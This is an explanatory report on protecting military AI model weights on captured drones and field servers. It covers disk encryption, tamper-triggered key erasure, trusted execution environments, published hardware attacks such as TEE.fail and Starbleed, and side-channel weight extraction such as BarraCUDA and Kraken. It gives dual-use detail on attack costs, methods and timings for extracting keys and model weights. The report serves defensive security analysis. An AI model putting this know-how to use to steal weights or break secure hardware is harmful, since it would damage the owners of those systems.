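A small hardware token suits a laptop or a vehicle with a crew. U-Boot's *TKey Full Disk Encryption* documents one version for a widely used bootloader. The disk key comes from a password combined with a secret inside the token, so a thief needs both. A short PIN without such hardware is weak, because a computer that tries a thousand PINs a second gets through all one million six-digit PINs in under 17 minutes. The PIN has to go through a chip that limits the number of attempts.

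Getting the key from a peer suits a group of vehicles travelling together, but the peers need a way to check that the requesting device is still in friendly hands. Its identity key is weak evidence, because a captor would hold that too. A time limit helps, because a vehicle that restarts and requests the key within 30 seconds, from roughly where it was, is less likely to have been captured than one that requests it two days later. The owner can also split the key among five vehicles so that shares from any three are needed to use it. This stops one captured vehicle from unlocking another, but it fails when only two are in range.

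Keeping the key only in powered memory gives the best protection for a small drone. The crew loads the key before launch, and a crash that disconnects the battery erases it. Memory chips hold their contents briefly after losing power, and for longer when cold, so a careful design overwrites the key as the drone goes down instead of relying on the loss of power. The key can remain in memory if the drone lands with its battery connected, as the reconnaissance drone in the earlier example might.

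Splitting the drone's software and data into two groups, each unlocked differently, probably works better than using one method for everything. The flight software and a basic map can unlock automatically, so that a restart doesn't bring the drone down. The target-recognition model and mission data can depend on a key held in powered memory, which is lost if the power fails. A power fault would then leave the drone without target recognition for that sortie, but it could still fly home.

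#### Two layers for classified data

The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets encryption rules for US classified systems, lets agencies store classified data on commercial products under a programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified. The programme requires two independent layers of encryption for data at rest, so a thief who finds a flaw in one layer still has to break the other. For example, a self-encrypting drive could provide the outer layer and file-encryption software from another company could provide the inner one.

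The Jetson flaws show why using two layers is sensible and how it can fail. If ONEKEY's attack opened the outer layer, an inner layer that needed an operator's token would still protect the weights. But if both layers took their keys from the same start-up service to allow unattended restarts, one flaw could open both, even if the products were nominally independent.

### Anti-tamper policy and erasing the keys

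DoD treats physical protection as a design requirement. Its Directive 5200.47E, issued in 2015, defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical program information, the capabilities that give US forces a technical advantage. The policy covers both US and export versions of a system, and the Air Force leads it for the whole department. Delay is the more realistic goal, and it is enough if the army replaces the secret before an adversary can exploit it.

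Much of the detailed guidance is classified or restricted, so outsiders can't say how well any particular drone meets it. FIPS 140-3, the public standard for encryption hardware, gives some idea of the range of tamper protection. At Level 2, a device must show visible evidence that someone opened it. At Level 3, it must erase its unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover. At Level 4, it must have a protective envelope that detects attempts to get in from any direction.

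Designers can detect an intrusion with a mesh of fine wires around the circuit board, light sensors inside a closed case, or monitors for abnormal voltage and temperature. Oesch and colleagues note that some FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits, include voltage and temperature sensors and can erase their keys automatically. Most of these alarms need power, so a captor can get past them by waiting for the battery to run out.

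A device usually responds to a tamper alarm by erasing its keys (zeroization), because erasing a key is much faster than erasing the data it protects. Overwriting a four-gigabyte model at 400 megabytes a second takes ten seconds, and flash storage may keep old copies of blocks it has moved. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, and a chip can wipe it almost instantly.

A key stored in fuses is harder to erase because a burned fuse can't be reset to zero. Burning all the remaining bits would destroy the key, but on a Jetson the SecurityMode fuse blocks most later writes. It is better to erase the header at the start of the encrypted disk, which holds the disk's master key in encrypted form. Without the header, the rest of the disk is unreadable. Erasing it doesn't help if the captor copied the header before the alarm went off.

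#### The EP-3 on Hainan

Before automatic erasure, crews destroyed secrets by hand. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. The crew had less than half an hour in a badly damaged aircraft to destroy what they could, so they attacked the equipment with an axe and poured coffee into it. A joint Navy and NSA review, which The Intercept published in 2017, found that the crew had little training in emergency destruction and that classified material survived. China kept the aircraft for about three months and returned it in pieces.

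The EP-3 crew had some warning, plenty of people and a strong reason to succeed, but still failed. An infantry unit abandoning a vehicle under fire may have less time. The case is weaker evidence against a manual switch, because the crew had to deal with racks of equipment and piles of paper. If all of it had depended on one key in one erasable chip, a single switch might have been enough. A crewed vehicle should therefore have both a manual switch and an automatic trigger, since the RQ-170's reported failure to erase its data suggests that an automatic trigger can fail as well.

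### When an enemy sets off the alarm

An alarm that erases keys also gives an attacker a way to disable the device. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can trigger the alarm may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. On a battlefield, the enemy might not need to touch the device. If a drone is programmed to treat loss of GPS and radio as a sign of capture, anyone with a jammer can make it erase its model.

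False alarms do the same damage. Suppose 500 drones each fly two hours a day, for a daily total of 1,000 flight hours, and a sensor gives one false alarm per 10,000 flight hours. The army would lose a working model about every ten days, even if no enemy tried to trigger an alarm. Hard landings, heat and bad batteries could raise the false alarm rate.

Designers can reduce the risk by grading the response. A sign that an enemy can produce from a distance, such as jamming, should at most trigger a reversible response, such as asking the operator to authenticate again after landing. Permanent erasure should require evidence that is hard to create remotely, such as a broken mesh inside the case. Designers can also require two different sensors to agree before erasure. This cuts false alarms, but it lets a skilled captor prevent the erasure by disabling either sensor.

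Limiting what the tamper response erases helps more. If it erases the target-recognition model but leaves the flight controls intact, an enemy who triggers it spoils the mission without bringing down the aircraft. The unit also needs a way to reload the keys afterwards, preferably at the launch site rather than at a depot in another country.

These measures only partly answer the objection. Keeping a heart monitor or a missile-warning sensor working may matter more than protecting its secrets, and the right design then raises an alert and keeps running. For a cheap drone that carries the same model as several thousand others, it usually makes sense to accept some lost sorties. The designer has to choose the response before deployment, because a captured drone can't contact an operator for a decision.

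### Flaws that nobody can patch

The worst flaws are in the root of trust itself, because a software update cannot fix them. An update replaces stored code, but the BootROM is part of the chip's physical structure. An update also cannot add an earlier check, because the BootROM is the first code to run. The owner can restrict access to the vulnerable port, stop trusting the device with valuable secrets, or buy a new chip.

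Starbleed is the best-known example in FPGAs. An FPGA loads its circuit design from an encrypted file each time it starts. Ender, Moradi and Paar showed in *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2020) that an attacker could make Xilinx 7-Series chips decrypt that file and reveal it piece by piece. They recovered one complete design in 3 hours and 42 minutes, and could also create altered designs that the chip accepted as genuine. Earlier attacks on these chips needed laboratory measuring equipment, but this one needed only access to the port that loads the design. Xilinx confirmed the flaw a day after hearing of it, and also confirmed that it could not be fixed without changing the silicon.

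The attackers got the chip to use the key for them, so they never had to extract it. Roughly the same thing happened with Jetson's disk-key service. A device can therefore keep its key on the chip, as promised, and still expose everything the key protects. Starbleed did not affect Xilinx's newer UltraScale chips, so it is weak evidence about FPGAs in general. But the 7-Series accounted for about 35% of Xilinx's revenue when the work was published, and Ender and colleagues point out that such chips stay in service for decades.

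Nvidia's processors have had similar flaws. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* documents one in the recovery mode of older Tegra chips that undermined the entire root of trust and exposed secrets burned into the fuses. Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, presented in December 2025, describes another that affects every Tegra X2, a chip used in the older Jetson TX2 and in two generations of Tesla's Autopilot computer.

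The location of a flaw can matter more than its severity. In February 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) alerted users to a serious flaw in the Jetson AGX Orin's recovery mode that let someone holding the device load untrusted code. It seems similar to the Tegra flaws, but this one was in replaceable firmware, and Nvidia released an update.

#### Signatures that have to outlast quantum computers

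An algorithm built into a BootROM, like a bug in one, can't be changed after the chip is made. Most chips check start-up signatures made with RSA or ECDSA, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key of either from its public key. The public key has to accompany the bootloader, so it isn't secret. An enemy with one captured drone and such a computer could sign malicious start-up software that every drone using the same key would accept.

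The NSA's 2022 plan for national security systems, CNSA 2.0, prioritizes software and firmware signing. Under the plan, suppliers should prefer quantum-resistant signatures by 2025 and use nothing else by 2030. The earliest methods it recommends, LMS and XMSS, rely only on hash functions, which quantum computers weaken far less than they weaken current signature methods. However, each signature uses up a one-time key, and the release office must keep track of these keys because reusing one can let an attacker forge signatures. Restoring a signing computer from an old backup could cause such reuse.

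Nvidia lists XMSS among the signature types that the older Jetson Orin accepts at start-up, but lists only RSA and ECDSA for the newer Jetson Thor. The set-up guide for Thor includes a command for generating XMSS keys but states that the chip does not currently support them.

An owner can't easily change an Orin's start-up keys later. According to Nvidia's *PKC Key Revocation*, the device holds up to three keys, all of the same type. If the owner wants to be able to revoke any of them, the factory has to fuse them all when it sets up the device, and nobody can revoke the last one. An Orin that leaves the factory with RSA keys will therefore always accept RSA signatures, even though the chip can check XMSS.

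Thor is more flexible, with 16 keys that can be of different types, but its last key is also permanent. If that key is RSA or ECDSA, the device will keep accepting its signatures after the owner revokes the other 15. Nvidia's sample list for Thor includes XMSS keys, so an owner might be able to reserve places for them now and switch to them if support arrives. A buyer who expects to keep a vehicle beyond 2030 should get that support confirmed in writing for the chips being delivered, before the factory burns the fuses.

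## Isolating the model while it runs

Disk encryption no longer protects the weights once the device has decrypted them into main memory, where they normally stay until it shuts down. Anyone who controls the operating system or gains access to the memory chips can then copy them. A cold boot attack can read what remains in those chips even just after the device loses power. According to *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), a study of smart-home devices, researchers have extended this attack to mobile and embedded hardware. Many designs therefore keep secrets in memory on the processor chip, which loses its contents much sooner. That memory can easily hold a 32-byte key, but not four gigabytes of weights.

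### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose code and data the rest of the system, including the operating system, cannot read or change. Programs outside it can only send it a task and receive the result. The Jetson service that produces the disk passphrase runs inside a TEE.

Confidential computing means running a whole workload inside a TEE on a machine that somebody else controls, usually a cloud provider's server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the workload's memory, guards it against tampering and signs a record of the software it loaded, which the customer can check before trusting the machine. Confidential computing is one use of a TEE, and a TEE on a small device may isolate programs from one another without encrypting memory.

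A cloud customer distrusts the machine's owner from the start, whereas an army trusts its own field server until an enemy captures it. Whether confidential computing still works after capture depends heavily on the kind of trusted execution environment (TEE). Confidential computing might reassure vendors who hesitate to send private weights into a combat zone, since *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that hardware isolation can protect a provider's model on a customer's machine.

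### TrustZone on small devices, encrypted memory on servers

Arm TrustZone, the usual TEE on small devices, divides the system into an ordinary side and a secure side. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) explain in *DarkneTZ* that every memory request carries an extra bit marking which side it came from, and the hardware blocks ordinary requests to secure memory. This stops a hostile program on the ordinary side, but it doesn't encrypt the data in the memory chips. Designers have to add encryption separately, as the research system GuardiaNN does, according to the European software research cluster ITEA.

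On server processors, Intel's SGX isolates a single application, while Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV and Arm's CCA isolate an entire virtual machine, as *MammothDP* (2026) describes. Most of these systems encrypt data before it leaves the processor for main memory. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell server GPUs extend this protection to the accelerator. According to *C8s* (2026), such a GPU must be paired with a server processor that also supports confidential computing.

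The slowdown on these servers can be small. *From Models to Services* reports an overhead below 7% for most language-model queries on Hopper, falling towards zero for larger models and longer inputs. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), however, reports substantial performance losses when a server handles many requests at once. The overhead on a field server that answers one small unit at a time is probably closer to that in *From Models to Services*.

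*C8s* describes weights as encrypted in GPU memory, while *CloakLM* (2026) describes them as plain text behind access controls, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. The second account is more convincing because it explains the engineering choice. If it is correct, a cloud customer may not care, but a laboratory holding a captured server could try to read the weights, although it would first have to get inside the GPU package.

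Accelerators on small boards mostly remain outside the boundary. *TEE-X* (2026) runs large vision models in TrustZone on Nvidia's Linux software, but does the calculations on the CPU because using the GPU could expose the weights. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *ASGARD* that earlier designs for running a whole model in TrustZone either had the same restriction or needed large changes to the accelerator makers' closed software. They instead propose drawing the boundary with virtualisation, the technique that separates virtual machines.

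Accelerator protection is a little further along on phones. TZ-LLM, a research design by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), lets TrustZone and the ordinary operating system take turns on a phone's neural processing unit. It doesn't show that the accelerator on any particular drone computer is protected. A buyer who reads "supports TrustZone" on a data sheet should ask whether the protected boundary includes the accelerator.

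Encrypting an accelerator's memory also adds substantial overhead. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) attributes much of it to the extra data that the chip must move to detect tampering. The slowdown is worst for accelerators that already spend most of their time waiting for memory, and a battery-powered drone has little spare capacity to make up for the delay.

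### Fitting a large model into a small protected space

Mo and colleagues put the secure memory of a typical edge device at around 16 mebibytes. The four-gigabyte model from the earlier example is about 240 times larger. Small models can fit whole. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) extended its TrustZone software to the Jetson AGX Orin, but the demonstration used a model that only recognised handwritten digits. Running an entire neural network in a TEE also slows it by about 50 times, according to a figure cited in *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, a drone that normally processes 30 images a second would take nearly two seconds to process each one.

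#### Hiding selected layers

DarkneTZ, an early compromise, ran a neural network's early layers on the ordinary side of the processor and its last layers inside TrustZone. The device kept the protected layers encrypted until they were inside TrustZone. Protecting only the final layer added 3% overhead, and filling the available secure memory added up to 10%.

Mo and colleagues tested the design against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. For a military model, that could reveal whether an army had photographs of a certain base. With the final layer hidden, the attacker did no better than guessing. But the test is only weak evidence about model theft, because an attacker could still copy every layer outside TrustZone.

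Zhang and colleagues tested that threat three years later. They sorted earlier designs into five types and attacked an example of each. Some hid the first or last layers, one hid the largest 1% of the weights, one hid a random fifth of the layers, and one disguised the exposed weights mathematically.

Their attacker could download the public model that the private one was built from. Suppose an army fine-tunes a public vision model on pictures of enemy vehicles and runs it on a drone with the last layer hidden. Someone who captures the drone copies the exposed layers, uses the public model's last layer in place of the hidden one, and trains the result on a small number of the drone's outputs. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so the exposed layers already contain much of what the model learned from the army's pictures.

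| How much of the model the attacker could see | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Success at membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| None: the whole model ran in the TEE | 1 | 1 |
| Part: the five earlier kinds of split | 3.76 to 3.92 | 1.16 to 1.28 |
| All: no protection | 4.24 | 1.36 |

The figures are multiples of the result against a fully protected model. By this measure, the splits left a thief with 85 to 90% of the advantage that no protection would have given. The splits worked better against membership inference, the attack DarkneTZ was built to stop, but still left the attacker with 44 to 78% of the advantage.

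Moving more layers inside was not a simple fix, because the amount that needed hiding varied with the model and the data. A designer would have to repeat the attacks on each new model to find a safe setting. For an army that retrains every two months, that would add a security test to every release.

#### Separating the secret before training

Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, reverses the order of work. The designer starts with the public model and leaves its weights unchanged, then trains small additional pieces, called slices, on the private data and prunes as many of them as possible without losing much accuracy. Only the slices need the TEE, so the public part runs on the GPU, where a thief can learn only what was already available for download.

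In tests, this split protected the model as well as running all of it inside the secure enclave, with no loss of accuracy and about a tenth of the overhead of earlier splits. It suits an army that builds on open-weight models, where the fine-tuning is the part worth stealing. It is less useful for a finished model from a contractor, because the model has to be split before training, and it does not help a company whose entire model is private.

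The benchmark also set limits that a captor can ignore. It capped the attacker's queries at less than 1% of the number of training examples, and it assumed that the device returned only a label, such as "truck". Zhang and colleagues supported that assumption by checking 24 Android apps, all of which showed labels without confidence scores, but a drone's display may well show the scores. A captor can also run millions of queries on a drone, and so might train a good imitation of the model even if every weight stayed inside the TEE.

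More recent designs again disguise the weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models. The TEE releases an altered version of each weight matrix, the accelerator does the heavy multiplication with it, and the TEE converts the result into the correct answer. This allows a much larger model to run at a useful speed. But one of the five types of design that Zhang and colleagues defeated also relied on disguised weights, so a supplier should show that an attacker who has the public base model cannot undo its disguise.

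#### Checking the accelerator's work

An accelerator can also give wrong answers, perhaps because malware has altered its driver. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, showed how a TEE could catch this without repeating the calculation. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying an input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get an output *y*. Beforehand, the TEE chooses a secret list of random numbers, *s*, and stores the product *Ws*. When the GPU returns *y*, the TEE checks whether

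*y* · *s* = *x* · (*Ws*)

A correct answer always passes. If the TEE picks each number in *s* from a million possibilities, a wrong answer passes at most one time in a million. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full multiplication takes about 16.8 million steps and the check takes 8,192.

Slalom can also hide the input from the GPU. The TEE adds random numbers *r* to *x*, sends the sum, and subtracts *rW*, which it calculated in advance, from the result. In tests with SGX, Slalom ran 6 to 20 times faster than doing everything inside the TEE when it only checked the GPU's results, and 4 to 11 times faster when it also hid the inputs. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than the TEE, so even in the best case Slalom ran at less than half the GPU's speed.

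Slalom does not protect the weights from theft, because the GPU still needs *W* in plain form. It also would not catch the attacker in the earlier example who crops each image before it reaches the TEE. TEESlice uses the same check and masking for the data it exchanges with the GPU, and the GPU can hold its weights in plain form because those weights are public. *TEESlice* (2024), a later version of the work, describes this combination.

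Every split adds traffic between protected and unprotected code, and programmers make mistakes there. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (2025) examined real projects that use TEEs and found developers writing their own versions of standard security functions. In one router's firmware, hand-written encryption code gave correct results but had several weaknesses when run inside TrustZone. A sound published design can therefore still be unsafe in a particular product.

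### TEEs under physical attack

Designers built TEEs mainly to resist software attacks, and the tests of DarkneTZ and TEESlice assumed that the TEE itself was secure. Oesch and colleagues reject that assumption for captured devices because a TEE offers no isolation from attacks that exploit the chip's physics. They cite two past attacks, CLKSCREW, which broke TrustZone, and Plundervolt, which broke SGX. Both misused the processor's power-management controls to cause errors in protected calculations, and neither required physical access. These attacks show that a TEE's maker has to protect the controls for voltage and clock speed as well as memory, but they affected specific products and do not show that a current chip has the same fault.

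Research since 2024 has concentrated on attacks in which a small circuit board, called an interposer, is inserted between a server's processor and its memory. BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD's trusted execution environment, used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, and the chip makers responded with software fixes. Battering RAM, a later attack by the same researchers, got past those fixes. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, says the board cost less than 50 euros, broke the protections of both Intel and AMD servers, and left no trace. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects systems with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

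In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended memory-bus attacks to newer DDR5 servers. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They recovered the key used to attest an Intel server's software, although the machine counted as fully up to date. With that key, they could pass Nvidia's confidential-computing check while running the work unprotected. They also extracted a private key directly from an application inside SGX and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack itself takes about three minutes.

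These attacks all work because the servers' memory encryption, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled result every time. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without the encryption key. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the result at each write. According to Chuang and colleagues, dropping this variation allowed Intel to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The change that makes room for a large model on a field server thus also weakens the server's protection against anyone who captures it.

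Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th Generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption. The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards keep strangers away from the motherboard. But a contractor who offers these products as protection for captured devices is promising protection that Intel and AMD do not.

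A later attack, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone, without an interposer. The attackers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited weak access controls on its fuses to read the seed from which it derives its attestation keys. Milan servers are therefore at risk from this attack even before an adversary captures one.

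### What carries over to field hardware

| Finding | Field server with Intel or AMD processors | Small board with TrustZone |
|---|---|---|
| Software can cause faults through power controls | Possible, depending on the processor and its updates | Possible, depending on how the maker locks the controls |
| An interposer can extract keys from encrypted memory | Yes, on the affected processors | Not in the same form, because TrustZone alone doesn't encrypt memory |
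| Software can extract the root secret of EPYC Milan | Yes, if the server uses that processor | No |
| Physical attacks can recover secrets from embedded chips | Little direct evidence from these tests | Yes for the chips tested, and a serious warning for others |

TEE.fail doesn't apply to small boards, but that doesn't make them safer. If a board's memory is unencrypted, a captor who can tap the memory connection can read the data directly. Tapping it may be harder, however, because many small boards have their memory soldered in place, with no slot for an interposer.

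The evidence from embedded chips is closer to the case of a captured drone. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* describes UntrustZone, an attack that recovered TrustZone-protected credentials from on-chip memory. It also reports that contestants in a hacking challenge extracted secrets from the Raspberry Pi RP2350, a small chip designed to resist fault injection. Neither result shows how long an attack on a Jetson would take or what it would cost, so a buyer would need tests on the exact module. Captors may also get useful information without opening the case by reading a chip's built-in power sensors, as *HOMARD* (2026) demonstrated on Arm processors.

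The best defences available to field servers against the interposer attacks depend on guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only listed processors in known locations. A server in a truck would fail the first check. It could pass the second, but if an enemy captured the truck, it could keep passing until someone removed its processor from the list.

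Secure boot and sealed keys give a field server some protection against the TEE.fail attack, which required a modified operating system kernel as well as the interposer. A captor who cannot start an altered kernel must find a flaw in the approved software and exploit it while the server is still running with the model loaded.

Switching the server off makes the captor's job even harder, because it leaves no decrypted weights in memory for an interposer to read. A crew that expects to lose its vehicle should therefore shut the server down and take away the token that unlocks its disk, even if the supplier advertises confidential computing.

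## Recovering model weights from physical emissions

A captor who cannot read a model's weights from memory may still be able to recover them through a side channel. A side channel is unintended leakage, such as power use or radio emission, that reveals what a chip is computing. This method is slow and often unnecessary. The experiments in *Tessera* (2026) recovered every weight of three small networks from the shared memory of an older Jetson board, using only control of its operating system. Side channels start to matter once the owner has blocked this kind of memory access.

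### Why emissions depend on the data

A chip stores numbers as bits and draws a little extra current when a bit flips between 0 and 1. Changing a stored 5 (0101 in binary) to a 4 (0100) flips one bit, while changing a 7 (0111) to an 8 (1000) flips four and draws more current. The current also creates a weak electromagnetic field, which a nearby probe can pick up. Both signals show roughly how many bits flipped, but not the stored number.

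A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. The chip cannot do a long sum in one step, so it keeps a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input

An attacker who knows the input and the old total can guess the weight, work out the new total and predict how many bits will flip. Suppose the total starts at zero and the weight is either 3 or 5. With an input of 2, the new total is 6 (0110) or 10 (1010). Both flip two bits, so the measurement can't distinguish the two weights. With an input of 3, the new total is 9 (1001), which flips two bits, or 15 (1111), which flips four. Over many different inputs, the predictions from the correct guess match the measurements more closely than those from any wrong guess. The attacker then treats that weight as known and moves on to the next.

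Many other bits flip at the same moment, so one measurement gives almost no information about any one weight. But those other flips are unrelated to the attacker's guess, so they average out over enough measurements. Published attacks use thousands to millions of measurements.

Identifying a network's architecture takes far fewer measurements than recovering its weights. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) could tell from a single measurement which of 15 well-known network designs a Jetson Nano was running. They made the task easier by running the chip at a low clock speed and by practising on the same board they attacked. The result still matters because attacks on the weights start from a known architecture.

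### BarraCUDA on two Jetson boards

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security 2025) describes the first recovery of neural network weights from a GPU's emissions. The attacker needs A3 access, knowledge of the model's architecture and an identical board to practise on, and must observe the device processing many known inputs. To recover 8-bit weights, the attacker may also have to choose the inputs. The attack does not rely on software flaws, so fixing them does not stop it.

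| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Most measurements needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The target was EfficientNet-B0, a compact image-recognition network with about 5.3 million parameters, so even the larger set of recovered weights was less than 0.2% of the model. The experimenters also had not trained the network, so its weights were random numbers.

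Weights beyond the first layer were harder to recover on the newer board. In those layers, its chip adds four weighted inputs to the running total in one step, so the attacker has to guess four 8-bit weights together, which raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion. An attacker can isolate one weight by finding inputs that make the other three products zero, but Horvath and colleagues did not establish whether this works in deep layers. They judged full extraction to be beyond their own computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state.

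Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow guidelines that prevent physical access and information leakage. This advice is workable for hardware in a locked cabinet, but an army cannot follow it for a drone that may land behind enemy lines.

### Kraken: more from each measurement

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose circuits. Larger models rely mostly on Tensor Cores, specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) reported the first extraction of weights from Tensor Cores. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano.

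A GPU runs parallel threads in groups of 32, and several threads in a group may use the same weight on different inputs. BarraCUDA predicted the emissions of one thread, whereas Kraken predicted the combined emissions of all the threads in a group that shared a weight. Kraken also combined signals from different moments in one measurement when the chip reused that weight. For one weight, combining three such signals reduced the required measurements to about 10,000.

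The average gain is less clear. *Kraken* gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of measurements per weight and contrasts them with the "millions" that BarraCUDA needed. That figure is right for the older Jetson Nano and for the hardest weights on the Orin Nano. But BarraCUDA's average on the Orin Nano was already about 300,000, so the typical gain on that board may be threefold at most. Kraken's target had a faster clock and more parallel circuits, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to Kraken. Kraken also relied on chosen inputs to isolate each weight.

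#### The signal at one metre

The best-known part of *Kraken* is a separate experiment with an antenna placed 100 centimetres from the chip, behind glass. The target was an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, running the small language model Llama 3.2 1B. The emissions clearly showed how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generated. Statistical tests also showed that changing a single weight changed the signal.

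Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover a weight from the signal. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights, and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates using 2 million measurements. In tests on three parts of the model, the correct value ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They call exploiting this signal "not yet practical", which seems right given that the attacker needed seven of the eight weights in advance and identified the last in only one of three tests. A metal enclosure would block the signal at a distance, but someone who captures the device can remove the enclosure.

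#### Reading the answers instead of the weights

Emissions can also reveal what people are using a model for. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) measured emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran the same Llama model. They could tell with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words the model was generating. For words they had not trained their attack on, the correct token was among their top 100 guesses in 67% of cases, out of about 128,000 possible tokens. They also recovered the general meaning of users' prompts.

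This attack threatens a device still in service more than a captured one, because a captor cannot measure emissions from answers the device has already given. An attacker would have to hide a probe beside the device while its owner was using it. A spy would also lack the experimenters' advantages. They placed their probe directly under the processor, fixed the processor's speed, and used a timing signal from the board to isolate the right part of each recording.

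### How long a whole model would take

The published rate allows a rough estimate. If a model has *N* secret weights, each takes *m* minutes to analyse, and *k* computers share the work equally, then

time = *N* × *m* / *k*

At five minutes per weight, recovering one million weights would take one worker about 9.5 years, or a thousand workers about 3.5 days. Collecting the measurements takes extra time.

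The sum changes if most of the model is public. A common way to fine-tune a language model, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices beside a large one. As Horvath and colleagues point out, a thief who can download the original needs only the added weights. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 main blocks and a width of 2,048. Suppose an army adds a pair of matrices, each 2,048 by 8, to one large square matrix in every block. The secret part is then

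16 × 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 524,288 weights

| What is secret | Weights | One worker | A thousand workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The add-on alone | 524,288 | 5 years | 1.8 days |
| A small model | 1 million | 9.5 years | 3.5 days |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 50 years | 18 days |
| A full language model | 1 billion | 9,500 years | 9.5 years |

On these figures, a captor could recover the add-on's weights well within the two months that the army in the earlier example keeps a model in service. As a side effect of concentrating the secret in small pieces, TEESlice also leaves a captor with fewer weights to measure.

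However, every row assumes that the published five-minute rate carries over, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The rate comes from the first layer of an image network with 8-bit weights. For the Llama model on a desktop card, *Kraken* puts the search at up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) possibilities per weight, compared with 256 for an 8-bit weight. Choosing convenient inputs is also much harder with a language model, because it converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before calculating anything. If the army merges the add-on into the main weights before deployment, the two thin matrices no longer exist separately on the device.

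A thousand workers may not divide the job of recovering weights evenly, because the attacker needs each weight to find the next one in the same sum. Some sums in common image networks have 4,608 terms, so at five minutes per weight, one sum would take 16 days unless several workers can share the guesses for a single weight.

### Why trained models resist full recovery

The most useful check on these estimates is *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes researchers from both attacks. They simulated the measurements, which let them set the noise at any level and attack every layer. They first copied BarraCUDA's conditions, with random weights and an attacker who always knew the correct earlier values. They then adjusted the noise until their results matched BarraCUDA's recovery of about 86% of first-layer weights and 76% of second-layer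 weights.

The next test kept the noise and the 12.24 million measurements but switched to a trained network and made the attacker rely on previous guesses. The attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's. BarraCUDA and Kraken are therefore solid evidence that weights leak, but much weaker evidence that anyone can extract a complete trained model.

Part of the difficulty is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of 1/128, so if the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8. Two different weights then produce the same bits, and measurements cannot distinguish them for that input. Data also becomes less varied as it moves through a trained network, which discards detail to reach a decision, so the attacker has fewer distinct cases for telling the guesses apart.

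Even with no noise, the work needed to copy a network grew roughly exponentially with its depth. An accurate copy took 5,000 measurements for a network with 8 layers and 20,000 for one with 11. For one with 21 layers, 200,000 measurements were not enough, and the analysis had already cost over $5,000. Recovering a standard encryption key under the same ideal conditions takes fewer than ten measurements.

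Those counts are for a copy that performs as well as the original, which is much easier to obtain than the exact weights. With the 8-layer network, 150,000 noise-free measurements still left some weights wrong, although 5,000 were enough for a copy with the same accuracy. Recovering only some of the layers can also help an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. This took less data than training a copy from scratch, and deceptive images made with the resulting copy fooled the original more often. A supplier's assurance that nobody can recover the exact weights is therefore not enough.

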